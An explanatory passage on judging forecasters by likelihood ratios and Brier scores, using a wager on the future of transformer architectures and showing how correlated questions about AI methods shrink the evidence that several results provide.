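The first forecaster gave "no shift" a 90% chance and the second gave it 50%. If no shift occurs, the result favours the first by only 0.9/0.5, or 1.8 to 1, so someone who had trusted both equally should be 64% confident that the first had the better view. The second forecaster's score would be 25 times as bad, which overstates the evidence for the first. A shift would be more informative, since it would favour the second by 0.5/0.1, or 5 to 1.

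Forecasts of the wager can be scored in the same way. If the transformer side wins in January 2027, Metaculus's 98% will score 0.0004 and Manifold's 64% will score 0.13, but the result will favour Metaculus by only about 1.5 to 1. If the other side wins, the result will favour Manifold by 18 to 1. But if that side wins only because the judges decide that hybrids aren't transformers, the result would be a poor reason to trust Manifold about the future of AI.

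More questions should help. If the two forecasters give 10% and 50% on five independent questions and all five come out No, the evidence for the first is:

1.8⁵ ≈ 19 to 1

Confidence in the first forecaster would rise from 50% to 95%. But the questions about AI methods are far from independent. All four questions for 2036 are about the same five systems. A new learning rule might well need a new architecture, so one discovery could change two answers from No to Yes. Questions with different deadlines also overlap, because a field that hasn't left deep learning by 2030 is less likely to have left it by 2031. A ruling on hybrids could affect several answers at once.

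The effect on the evidence can be severe. Suppose the first forecaster is sure that the coming decade will be an ordinary one, in which each of five shifts has a separate 10% chance. The second gives a 50% chance to an ordinary decade and a 50% chance to an upheaval, in which each shift has a 90% chance. The second forecaster still gives 50% on every question. But their probabilities that all five come out No are now:

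- First forecaster: 0.9⁵ = 59%
- Second forecaster: 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30%

Five results in a row favour the first by 2 to 1, barely more than the 1.8 to 1 from a single question. Adding up the Brier scores would not show this, because the totals, 0.05 and 1.25, would be in the same ratio as before.

Questions whose answers depend on different causes would give better evidence. The share of academic papers that don't use gradient descent, the way factory robots are trained and the kind of chips companies buy could each change without the others. Forecasters could also give a probability for the whole set, such as the chance that all five answers will be No. The two forecasters in the example would then have to give 59% and 30%, which would show before the results came in that they disagree much less than their separate answers suggest.
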